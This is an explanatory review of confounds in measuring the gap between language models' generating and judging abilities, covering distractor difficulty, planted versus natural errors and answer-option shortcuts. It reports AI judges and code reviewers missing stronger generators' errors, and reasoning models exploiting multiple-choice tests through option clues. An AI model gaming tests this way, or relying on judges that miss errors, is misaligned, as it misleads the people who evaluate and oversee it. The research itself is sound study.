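# Confounds in comparing how well language models generate and judge answers

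## What is compared, and where an artifact can enter

The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a language model judges answers and how well it produces them. To measure it, researchers give a model the same questions with and without proposed answers attached. If the model scores higher with the proposed answers, researchers usually conclude that it can recognise correct answers that it cannot reliably produce. But the two scores come from different prompts, material and marking rules, and changing any of these can create or remove a gap without any change in the model's abilities.

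### Generation, selection and verification

The answer to the factual question "Which element has the chemical symbol Cs?" is caesium, and the answer to the maths problem "Which two prime numbers multiply to 8,639?" is 53 and 163.

In generation, the model gets only the question. It has to recall a name to answer the first question and search for a factor to answer the second. Someone who divides 8,639 by each prime in order, starting with 2, reaches the factor 53 on the sixteenth try.

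In selection, which many papers call discrimination, the model sees several candidates together and chooses the best. The wrong candidates are called distractors. Caesium might appear with cerium, chromium and calcium, and the pair 53 and 163 with the pairs 83 and 103, and 41 and 211. The model no longer needs to factor the number, and it can work by elimination. It can rule out 41 and 211 from the last digit alone, because their product ends in 1 and the correct product ends in 9.

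In verification, the model sees one candidate answer and says whether it is correct. For example, it might be asked whether cerium is the element with the symbol Cs, or whether 83 and 103 are factors of 8,549, which it can check with one multiplication. The model has no other candidate to compare with, and no guarantee that it has been shown a correct answer. "Judging" covers both selection and verification.

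Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, relate selection, verification and generation by imagining an oracle, a faultless solver, for each. A verification oracle can select by checking every candidate and returning the one it accepts. A selection oracle cannot verify, because it presupposes that one of the candidates is right. If a question has a single correct answer, a generation oracle can verify a candidate by producing that answer and comparing the two. A verification oracle can generate only by checking possible answers one at a time, which may take exponentially many checks. When a question has many correct answers, generation can be easier than verification. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving one an extra link, but much harder to decide whether two arbitrary networks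 differ in structure.

Real models err at all three tasks, so these relations do not determine which score will be higher. Chandak and colleagues measured all three on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions, and on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark. Selection scores were much higher than the other two. Verification and generation scores were close, with smaller models worse at verification. The verification test was strict, since a model got credit for a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. Even so, researchers can reach different conclusions about the same model depending on whether they measure judging by selection or by verification.

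### The rates, the gap and the confounds

A selection score is the share of questions on which the model picks the right candidate. Verification needs two numbers because a judge can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses these definitions, as does most of the field. A judge that marks every answer as correct has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that the weaker judges of olympiad-level proofs came close to this, marking nearly every step as correct.

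The gap is a model's judging score minus its generation score on the same questions. A model that answers 55% of the questions correctly and selects the right candidate for 70% of them has a gap of +15 points. A confound is anything that changes the gap without changing the model's skill at generating or judging answers. For example, replacing the option "cerium" with "Paris" in a question about caesium makes the right answer easier to select, even though the model knows no more chemistry than before. An artifact is the part of a measured gap that a confound produces.

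### Why the sign matters

Several lines of work assume that judging an answer is easier than generating one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, a 2026 paper on how models write specifications of acceptable answers, calls this the "working premise" of three practices: training on rewards that a program can check, sampling many answers to keep the best, and, more broadly, spending more computation when answering.

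Self-improvement depends most on the premise, because the model supplies its own teaching signal. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write fiction with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. The copy compared pairs of stories, and its preferences became the reward. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's stories to the original's in 70.5% of comparisons. Motwani and colleagues define the gap as the quality of the answer a model picks from N of its own attempts, minus the average quality of a single attempt. If the gap were zero, the copy's preferences would carry no information about quality, and training would reinforce them anyway.

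Answer filtering works by generating answers until a judge accepts one. Suppose the generator is right with probability p. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)).

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this share minus p the verifier gain. The gain is positive whenever the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, which is a weaker condition than a positive gap. A filter can therefore help even when the gap is negative. For example, if a model answers 90% of questions correctly and judges with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 70%, any average of those two rates is below its generation score, yet filtering raises accuracy from 90% to 96%. Across 37 models, Lu and colleagues found that the gain was smallest when a model filtered its own answers, which is discouraging for self-improvement.

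The stakes are higher in AI-assisted oversight because the judge stands between a capable system and its users. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike said a common theme of such proposals is that evaluation should be easier than generation. OpenAI relies on a similar assumption in its automated code reviewer, which uses the same underlying model as the code writer it checks. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes the writer produced alone, and that 46% of those comments led to a change in the code. They also monitor whether verification keeps a real advantage as both roles improve, but acknowledge that there is "no clean direct measurement of this".

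### Results that disagree

Published results differ on whether judging is easier than generating for language models. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found judging easier, as their models could verify newly taught facts before they could state them. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, found it harder, at least by human standards, as their models often matched or beat people at generating but did worse than people at selecting. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, found no reliable advantage for judging.

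In a small early experiment on the "harder" side, *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that answers trivia questions well can also mark other models' answers to them. They ran the experiment in December 2023 and presented it the following March at a student workshop of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The models are long obsolete, so the experiment is now of interest for its design.

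Oh and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a 2017 collection of quiz questions with reference answers. They discarded questions that were ambiguous, had answers that could change over time, or had several possible answers, leaving 905. Four models answered them: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM-2 and the much weaker open model Vicuna-13b. The researchers marked every answer by hand against the reference. Then GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 each wrote a marking rubric and applied it to the answers without access to the reference. A judge's score was the share of its verdicts that matched the human marks.

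| Judge | Own generation score | Judging GPT-3.5 | Judging GPT-4 | Judging PaLM-2 | Judging Vicuna-13b | Average judging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.79 | – | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | – | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 | – | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The average gaps are −17 points for GPT-3.5, −8 for GPT-4 and +4 for PaLM-2. Oh and colleagues concluded that models evaluate worse than they generate, but noted that Vicuna's answers caused most of the shortfall. Those answers caused nearly all of it. For the same judges, removing the Vicuna column shrinks the gaps for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to within two points of zero and increases PaLM-2's to +13.

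### Where the artifacts could enter

**The questions.** TriviaQA had been public for six years when the experiment ran, so the models may well have been trained on its questions and answers. That exposure might not help answering and judging equally. Oh and colleagues also kept only questions with one settled answer, which matters because it removed the cases where, by Chandak and colleagues' argument, generation is most likely to be easier than judging.

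A model's generation score is based on its own answers, while its average judging score is based on answers from three other models. The models' answers ranged from 88% correct for GPT-4 to 46% for Vicuna, and the wrong ones presumably also differed in how easy they were to spot. It may also matter whether a model is judging its own answers. When the judges assessed their own correct answers, GPT-4 failed to mark about 7.7% of them as correct, PaLM-2 about 4% and GPT-3.5 18%.

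**The prompt.** For generation, the models received a question with no instructions. For judging, they received a rubric, a choice of four labels ("correct", "incorrect", "partially correct" and "I don't know") and a statement that the answer was "AI-generated". The wording of the labels, their order and the statement about authorship could each have shifted verdicts. But the judges saw one answer at a time, so they could not compare options or favour one for its place in a list, as they could have in a selection test. Oh and colleagues also left the reference answer out of the prompt, so it could not have influenced verdicts that way.

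A judge that guesses between "correct" and "incorrect" will often agree with the human mark by luck, whereas a guess at a trivia question is almost never right, so the judging and generation scores have different chance baselines. The human markers and the judge may also have applied different standards. Vicuna often answered a question and then added invented quiz questions. Asked how many countries border the Sargasso Sea, it correctly replied that none do, then went on to the capital of the United Arab Emirates. Oh and colleagues counted such answers as correct, but the rubric in their sample judging prompt reserved "correct" for answers "without unnecessary details", so a judge could lose marks for following it. They also excluded from the score every "I don't know" and every verdict that stayed at "partially correct" after a second query. GPT-4 had responded "I don't know" when judging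 11.8% of Vicuna's answers.

Two judges can have similar accuracy but make different kinds of errors. In Oh and colleagues' counts of verdicts on questions that the judge itself had answered correctly, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 were almost equally accurate, at about 79% and 78%. But GPT-4 accepted 79% of correct answers (its TPR) and rejected 80% of wrong ones (its TNR), while PaLM-2 accepted 91% of correct answers and rejected only 16% of wrong ones. PaLM-2 also accepted 89% of other models' correct answers to questions that it had itself got wrong. Oh and colleagues treated this as unfaithful marking, since the verdicts did not follow from what the judge seemed to know. PaLM-2 could also have recognised answers that it could not recall, which would be evidence that judging is easier than generating. However, its TNR of 16% makes it more likely that PaLM-2 simply tended to accept answers whether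 or not they were correct.

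## How hard the wrong answers are to reject

PaLM-2 had a TNR of 16% on the wrong answers in Oh and colleagues' experiment, but it might have scored much higher on more obvious mistakes. A judging score therefore depends on the set of wrong answers as well as the judge, and changing the wrong answers can reverse the sign of the gap between generation and judging scores.

Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly. As a judge, it accepts 85% of right answers. It rejects 95% of wrong answers that are easy to spot but only 40% of those that are hard to spot.

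| Wrong answers shown | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All easy | 85% | 95% | 90% | +20 points |
| Half easy, half hard | 85% | 67.5% | 76.25% | +6.25 points |
| All hard | 85% | 40% | 62.5% | −7.5 points |

The gap reaches zero when about 73% of the wrong answers are hard. The share of hard wrong answers also affects how much filtering helps. Discarding the rejected answers raises accuracy from 70% to about 98% if all the generator's errors are easy to spot, but only to about 77% if they are all hard.

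Reward models score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy only relative to a stated distribution of answer pairs. Accuracy figures from two benchmarks with different answers therefore measure different things.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) also derives a limit on every judge's accuracy, using Le Cam's method, a standard tool in statistics. No judge can have a balanced accuracy above (1 + TV) / 2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of right and wrong candidates. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A balanced accuracy of 90% therefore requires a TV of at least 0.8. When every question has one settled answer, right and wrong answers never overlap, and the limit permits a perfect score. The limit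 falls below 100% when a judge relies on only some features of an answer, such as fluency or consistency, because a good wrong answer can share those features with a right one.

### Easy and hard distractors in an early experiment

*The Generative AI Paradox* contains an early demonstration of the effect. West and colleagues ran the experiment in mid-2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still instructive. They compared the models with people on 13 language datasets. For generation, crowd workers graded the models' answers and the datasets' human-written reference answers. For selection, crowd workers chose from the options themselves. On ten datasets, at least one model beat the human-written answers at generation but lost to the crowd workers at selection. On seven of those ten, both models did.

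The human baseline partly controls for how hard the distractors are to reject, since people and models chose from the same options. If the options were simply difficult, people would have done poorly too. But the baseline cannot show whether a model selects better than it generates, because that requires comparing the model's selection with its own generation.

Eleven of the datasets came with wrong answers, but West and colleagues had to make them for the other two, XSUM and FaithDial. XSUM asks for a short summary of a news article, and FaithDial asks for a conversational reply that stays faithful to a given passage. The easy wrong answers were correct answers to different items, so they were usually off topic. For the hard ones, the researchers replaced up to two names or other entities in the source text with others of the same type from the same document, then had GPT-4 write an answer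 from the altered text. These answers read well and stayed on topic but contained a false detail.

On XSUM, GPT-4 chose the right summary 100% of the time against easy distractors and 19% of the time against hard ones. Its accuracy fell much less on FaithDial. West and colleagues noticed that models made most of their mistakes when the responses were long and difficult, as in summaries of lengthy documents. People were consistently accurate against both easy and hard distractors.

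GPT-4's score of 19% is below the 25% expected from guessing, since each item had three distractors, and on 500 items a guesser would rarely score that low. GPT-4 seems to have preferred the distractors. It had written them itself, whereas people had written the right answers, so a preference for its own style could have contributed, along with a failure to notice the false detail. The human baseline doesn't rule this out, because such a preference would make the distractors harder for GPT-4 than for a person. The method used to create the distractors also doesn't guarantee that they are wrong. If GPT-4 left the altered name out of its summary, the distractor could be accurate, although the high human scores suggest that this was uncommon.

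The comparison used only two datasets, and the hard distractors mattered more in one than in the other. The preprint also described a middle level of difficulty, made by inserting random entities from the training data into the correct answer, but the final version kept only the two extremes. Three crowd workers marked each item, and pairs of workers agreed 90–97% of the time. This agreement rate is weak evidence that the grading was reliable, because most answers received the same label. If workers marked 95% of answers as acceptable at random, they would still agree about 90% of the time.

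In a parallel test with images, judging appeared either easier or harder than generating, depending on which bad pictures the judge had to reject. The image generator Midjourney produced an acceptable picture for 85% of captions from the COCO dataset, counting the best of four attempts. OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, then chose between a good picture and a bad one. It scored 100% when the bad picture belonged to a different caption, but 63% when the bad picture was a failed attempt at the same caption. The generator and the judge were different models, so the difference between their scores is not a gap in the strict sense.

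### Errors from weak and strong generators

In most applications, the wrong answers are the generator's own mistakes, so how hard they are to reject depends on the generator. Zhou and colleagues measured this by using 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) as both generators and verifiers. They took 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 ordinary-language reasoning problems from 12 benchmarks.

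Each generator answered each problem 64 times. The researchers kept eight of each 64 answers, four right and four wrong where possible, and every verifier judged answers from all 15 generators. The verifiers wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict and never saw the reference answer.

Strong models err mostly on hard problems, while weak models also err on easy ones, so a simple comparison of generators would have mixed the effect of the generator with the effect of problem difficulty. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the TNR only on problems where every generator had given at least one wrong answer in its 64 attempts. They randomly drew one wrong answer per problem from each generator and averaged the results over eight draws. For the TPR, they used only problems that every generator had solved at least once.

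On the maths problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If it accepted 95% of the correct answers in both cases, its balanced accuracy would fall from about 82% to 56%. The gap may be unusually large because the two Qwen models are related, but nearly all verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger generators in all three subject areas. The trend also appeared with two other verification prompts and with a 235-billion-parameter verifier, and it was weaker for verifiers that reasoned at length before answering. The share of correct answers that verifiers accepted was mostly above 70% and rose only slightly with the strength of the generator.

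Strong generators' wrong answers are harder to reject because they tend to contain a different kind of mistake. One problem asked for the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes at random get an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then added the probability of that case to the even total, got 1, and declared an odd sum impossible. A verifier can reject this answer without solving the problem, because the answer contradicts itself. Strong generators more often miss a case early on and then reason correctly from that mistake, so the verifier has to notice the missing case.

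Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation on a larger scale by having GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. These surface errors were rarer in wrong answers from stronger generators.

Faulty reference answers may account for some of the fall. If a benchmark's reference answer is wrong, a correct solution gets marked wrong, and a verifier that accepts it appears to have missed an error. Strong generators make few real mistakes, so such cases would form a larger share of their supposed errors. Keeping only the problems on which every generator was marked wrong does not exclude those with faulty references, and probably raises their share. Zhou and colleagues rechecked whether answers matched the reference in a different notation, but this would not catch a wrong reference.

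The same verifier can look much more effective with one generator than with another. On 181 maths problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. The smaller model gained more because its mistakes were easier to filter out.

### Why hard problems lower the TPR instead

Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 generators failed it. They found no consistent relationship between difficulty and ordinary verifiers' TNR, the share of wrong answers they reject. Difficulty mainly affected how verifiers judged correct answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, verifiers in the study wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

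Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. A generator correctly answered 1/3. GPT-4o, as the verifier, correctly found that two of the six balls in Bob's bag would make the contents match if returned, but then gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the answer.

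In a larger sample of GPT-4o's verdicts, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake of this kind in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. Such mistakes are therefore a major cause, but most of the wrongful rejections had no detected solving error.

Solving the problem and comparing answers also explains why the TNR can stay high on problems that the verifier cannot solve. A verifier with a wrong answer will reject the right one, but it will also reject any wrong answer that differs from its own. When there are few possible answers, balanced accuracy can fall below chance. If a question has three options and the verifier always solves it wrongly, its TPR is zero. A wrong candidate matches the verifier's own choice half the time, so the TNR is 50% and balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options and evenly spread mistakes, the same verifier would have a TNR of 89% and a balanced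 accuracy of 44%. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracies below 50% on the hardest reasoning problems, some of which had only three options.

Measuring the gap between generation and judging scores therefore requires separate controls for problem difficulty and generator strength. Harder problems lower the generation score, and they also lower the judging score by reducing the TPR. A stronger generator of candidate answers lowers the judging score by reducing the TNR, but it doesn't change the judge's own generation score.

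### Do planted errors predict natural ones?

Researchers can create wrong answers on purpose or sample them from weak or strong models. Creating them is convenient because the researcher knows what is wrong and where, and can make as many errors as needed. Sampling produces mistakes that models really make, but someone has to determine which answers are wrong, and strong models produce few wrong answers.

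For its questions of fact, *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, collected both ordinary model answers and answers from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. Reward models scored lowest when all the wrong answers were ordinary ones, but using only those would have made the test smaller. The final version therefore combined 213 items with ordinary wrong answers and 269 with answers from instructed models, and its difficulty depends partly on that ratio.

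Researchers who plant errors in papers also decide how obvious those errors are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and labelled them subtle, clear or blatant. It acknowledges that its categories may not match natural errors, and that a "subtle" citation error may not be as hard to find as a "subtle" mathematical one. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested several systems on 100 planted errors, spread evenly over its categories, although some kinds may be much more common in real papers. All the systems struggled with omissions, and all missed the same seven errors. The even spread fixes how much omissions count towards the total, however often they occur in real papers. The paper says its most important limitation is that the relationship between its planted errors and natural ones is unknown.

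Two studies from late 2026 compare planted and natural errors directly. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. For each of 42 designs, Mahmud used a correct module, one with a real bug from a language model, and one with a planted bug, such as a swapped operator. The reviewers saw one module at a time. Together, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Ten of the 12 models missed more real bugs than planted ones. Mahmud suggests that this is because a planted bug changes a single visible symbol, while a real bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. This resembles Zhou and colleagues' account of strong generators, whose mistakes fit the reasoning around them.

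The miss rate tripled, but balanced accuracy differed by only about two points, because both TNRs were high and the reviewers wrongly rejected about a fifth of the correct modules in both cases. The real bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of coding models, while the reviewers included newer and stronger systems such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4. The difference might well have been larger if the bugs had come from a generator as capable as the reviewers.

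Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, found a much larger discrepancy. They audited a score used to decide whether to show or withhold a model's answer to a question about a database. The score combines fixed program checks, a GPT-5 mini judge and the agreement among five attempts by the answering model, GPT-5.1. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. A program could detect four kinds, such as a query to a table that does not exist, and the score withheld all of these. Detecting the other four, which included wrong time periods and incomplete answers, depended on the judge, and the score withheld 70–90% of them.

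Those percentages overstate how well the score works, because it had already withheld 33–42% of the same answers before anyone altered them. For the four kinds of error whose detection depended on the judge, planting an error raised the share withheld by 37 to 48 percentage points. Among answers that GPT-5.1 produced unaided, the score withheld 43.7% of the wrong ones and 35.7% of the right ones, a difference of 8 points. These wrong answers were typically valid queries that answered a slightly different question, and none of the program checks could catch that.

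A model had labelled the natural answers as right or wrong, and its labels were not fully stable. A later relabelling changed 114 of the 410 wrong answers to right. If all 114 were right, and the score withheld them as often as other right answers, then it withheld about 47% of the genuine errors, still far below its rate for planted ones. The score has several parts, so the result does not isolate the judge, but it does show that success on planted errors can be a poor guide to how well a complete checking system catches natural ones.

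Planted errors may not substitute for natural ones even when they match them in kind. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) drew 10,000 samples from a generator of artificial errors at each point where a model had made a mistake of its own. The samples included nearly all of the models' natural errors, yet training on artificial errors failed to teach the models to correct themselves. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment tested training rather than judging.

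The evidence consistently indicates that tests with planted errors overstate how well judges detect natural ones. The overstatement ranges from about two points of balanced accuracy in Mahmud's comparison to most of the apparent benefit in Venkat and Anjali's, so it varies too much for a fixed correction. Planted errors are still useful for testing whether a judge can detect a particular kind of fault at all.

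### Controlling for the wrong answers

The basic control is to fix the source and strength of the wrong answers and report both. When comparing judges, researchers should give every judge the same wrong answers to the same problems. They should name the models that produced the answers, give those models' accuracy on the problems, and report the TNR separately for each source. If they planted errors, they should describe how they did so and how often the judge rejects the unaltered originals. To compare generators, they can follow Zhou and colleagues and use only problems that every generator sometimes gets wrong, which keeps problem difficulty from interfering.

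If the result is meant to predict how well a judge will work in a real system, the wrong answers should come from that system's generator. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that they should, because the chance of wrongly accepting an answer varies from one answer to the next, and an average can conceal this. Suppose a judge accepts 40% of wrong answers. If each wrong answer has a 40% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, 6.4% will pass three checks. If the judge always accepts the same 40% and always rejects the rest, 40% will pass all three. Only the generator's own errors can show how many of its wrong answers the judge would accept every time. These errors change as a generator trains, so a TNR measured at the start of training can soon be out of date.

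Researchers who want a hard set should avoid selecting items that the judges they are testing got wrong. Mahmud assembled 22 designs on which at least half of the 12 reviewers had made a mistake, and the reviewers' mean accuracy fell from 86% on the full set to 67% on these. Part of that drop comes from selecting designs the same reviewers had got wrong, and Mahmud recommends using the set to test future models rather than these 12.

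The wrong answers that judges accept most often also need checking, because some may be right. Mahmud's collection originally had 120 pairs of modules. In six of them, the "buggy" module worked correctly and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers had apparently missed. Before Mahmud removed them, most of the twelve models seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one generator. Afterwards, nine missed none of that generator's bugs.

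## Answer options that give the answer away

A model can select the right option from a list by using any difference between it and the few wrong ones, even a difference unrelated to the question. It can therefore easily reject a wrong answer in a list that it would accept if it judged that answer alone. As a result, selection scores can exceed generation scores even if the model is no better at recognising correct answers than at producing them.

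### Ways to exploit a list

Some clues are in the wording of individual options. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) examines a version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, that has two options per question. In this version, 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. True answers also tend to be longer and more hedged. A simple statistical classifier using six such features, without access to the questions, told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time.

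Other clues appear only when the options are compared with each other. In one MMLU-Pro question about the entropy of an expanding gas, Chandak and colleagues noticed that nine of the ten options had the unit J/K, while the right answer was 0 with no unit. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle" without the question, which asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Gemini correctly chose the car engine, the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the glass bottle.

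A model can also eliminate options that wouldn't make sense for any question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) gives the example of a question from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one of the wrong ones is "perform various everyday transactions", a phrase the law doesn't use. Someone who knows the civil code could reject that option without reading the question.

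A model that sees both the question and the options can work backwards from the options. If x³ + 2x = 33 and the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5, it can try each number instead of solving the equation. It can also solve the equation incorrectly and choose the option nearest its result, which may still be right. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) studied models that reason at length before answering. Choosing the nearest option accounted for about 23% of the cases where such a model was right with the options and wrong without them.

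These strategies distort the gap to different degrees. Trying each number in an equation is verification, so any advantage it brings is part of what the gap should measure. Spotting a missing unit doesn't involve verifying the answer, so any advantage from it should not count. Elimination is an intermediate case because it draws on knowledge of the subject, but not necessarily the knowledge the question was meant to test.

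### Answering without the question

The usual way to test for these clues is to hide the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the answer options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model beat a baseline that always chose the most common answer letter.

Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option from the options alone. Where a benchmark had separate training questions, they used those. Otherwise, they trained on a random half of the test questions and measured accuracy on the other half.

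| Benchmark | Accuracy without the question | Chance | Share of the distance from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39% | 25% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 34% | 10% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 41% | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51% | 10% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 83% | 50% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (everyday situations to complete) | 93% | 25% | 91% |

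Two of these benchmarks were meant to fix the problem. TruthfulQA v2 has only one wrong option per question because the right answer in the original version was often the odd one out. GoldenSwag is a subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, with many of the questions that models could answer from the options removed. Removing these questions lowered the scores of models that were prompted with the options without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning gave higher accuracy on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag (93% against 87%).

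Model-written distractors seem to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to add wrong answers to MMLU questions, raising the number of options per question from four to ten. Chance accuracy fell from 25% to 10%, yet the classifier's accuracy rose slightly. The right answers still came from the original exams, so an option's style could reveal whether GPT-4 Turbo had added it. HellaSwag also combines human-written right answers with model-written wrong ones, and it had the highest choice-only accuracy in *Artifacts or Abduction*. But different authorship cannot be the whole explanation, because the classifier also scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model had written the questions and all the options.

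The classifier's result shows that the options contain usable clues, but not that an ordinary model uses them. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone before fine-tuning and 41% after. Raman and colleagues prompted models with only the options from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and adjusted for the number of options. Most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, the reverse of the classifier's result. This is probably because the classifier could learn the style of GPT-4 Turbo's distractors from labelled examples, which the prompted models did not have.

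A correct answer given without the question doesn't always mean the item is bad. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read models' reasoning on ARC, a set of school science questions, and found that the models often tried to guess the missing question. When this led to a correct answer, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when the answer was incorrect. This kind of success should not inflate the gap, because a model that can see the question gains nothing by guessing it.

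### Selection, verification and generation on the same questions

Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of several sizes on MMLU-Pro and Qwen2.5 models on the hardest level of MATH, and found that selection scores far exceeded verification and generation scores. Judging by the selection scores, models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters had nearly mastered both benchmarks. In generation, even the 32-billion-parameter models scored only around 60%. For MMLU-Pro, another model graded the generated answers by matching them to the reference.

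A gap between generating and judging answers that appears with multiple choice can disappear when the model judges one answer at a time. On the hardest MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 52% when generating answers and 50% when verifying them, but much higher when selecting from several options.

Similar totals do not mean that the model succeeded on the same problems. Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement with generation results was only 0.43 for verification and 0.26 for selection. In 85% of the disagreements between selection and generation, the model chose the right option but could not produce the answer.

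The strict marking of verification, where one mistake makes the whole question count as wrong, also helps to close the gap. *Artifacts or Abduction* uses a more lenient rule that makes verification comparable with selection. If the model accepts the right option and others, it gets the expected score from guessing among the options it accepted. If it accepts none, it gets the expected score from guessing among all the options, and if it accepts only wrong ones, it gets zero.

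Suppose a judge has a TPR and a TNR of 90%, errs independently on each option, and sees four options per question. It scores 66% under the strict rule, 79% under the lenient rule and 90% on balanced accuracy. For a model that generates the right answer 75% of the time, the gap would be −9, +4 or +15 points, respectively.

The comparison also needs questions that make sense without their options. "Which of the following is correct?" has no answer on its own, and many other questions rely on the options to show how specific the answer should be. Leaving such questions in lowers the generation score and inflates the gap. After a model had removed the obvious cases from MMLU-Pro, Chandak and colleagues checked 800 questions by hand and found that only 493 were specific enough and had a single correct answer. They also checked the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and kept 126.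 Even on those, scores fell by more than 20 points when models had to answer without the options.

### Do models use the clues when they can see the question?

A model that can guess the answer from the options alone may still work from the question when it has one. When Gemma 3 27B answered the entropy question, it calculated 2.88 J/K and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K. It did not choose the bare 0, even though that option stood out from the others.

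Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this more systematically. They searched six commonsense benchmarks for pairs of questions in which each question's right answer was a plausible wrong answer to the other. They then gave both questions the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain". A model that ignored the questions would choose the same option both times and score 50%. On the resulting 820 questions, 12 models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original benchmarks (Kendall's τ of about 0.9). Balepur and Rudinger concluded that the models did not owe their high rankings to shortcuts that rely only on the answer options.

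That is good evidence about rankings, but the gap depends on the scores themselves. If shortcuts added ten points to every model's selection score, the ranking would stay the same and every gap would be ten points too large. The evidence also comes from early models, such as LLaMA-2 and Falcon.

*New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by comparing the benchmark's old and new versions. It argued that capable models would have scored higher on the old version if the extra wrong options had helped them find the odd one out. Nearly all scored higher on the new one. But guessing would also score higher on the new version, which has two options instead of five or six, so this is weak evidence that models ignored the clues.

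Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without answer options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Part of this gain is luck, so the researchers also calculated what each model would score if it guessed on every question it could not answer without options. A model that answers 60% of questions without options would reach 70% by guessing among four options on the rest. If it scores 90% with options, guessing does not explain the other 20 points. Nearly every model scored higher with options than guessing would predict.

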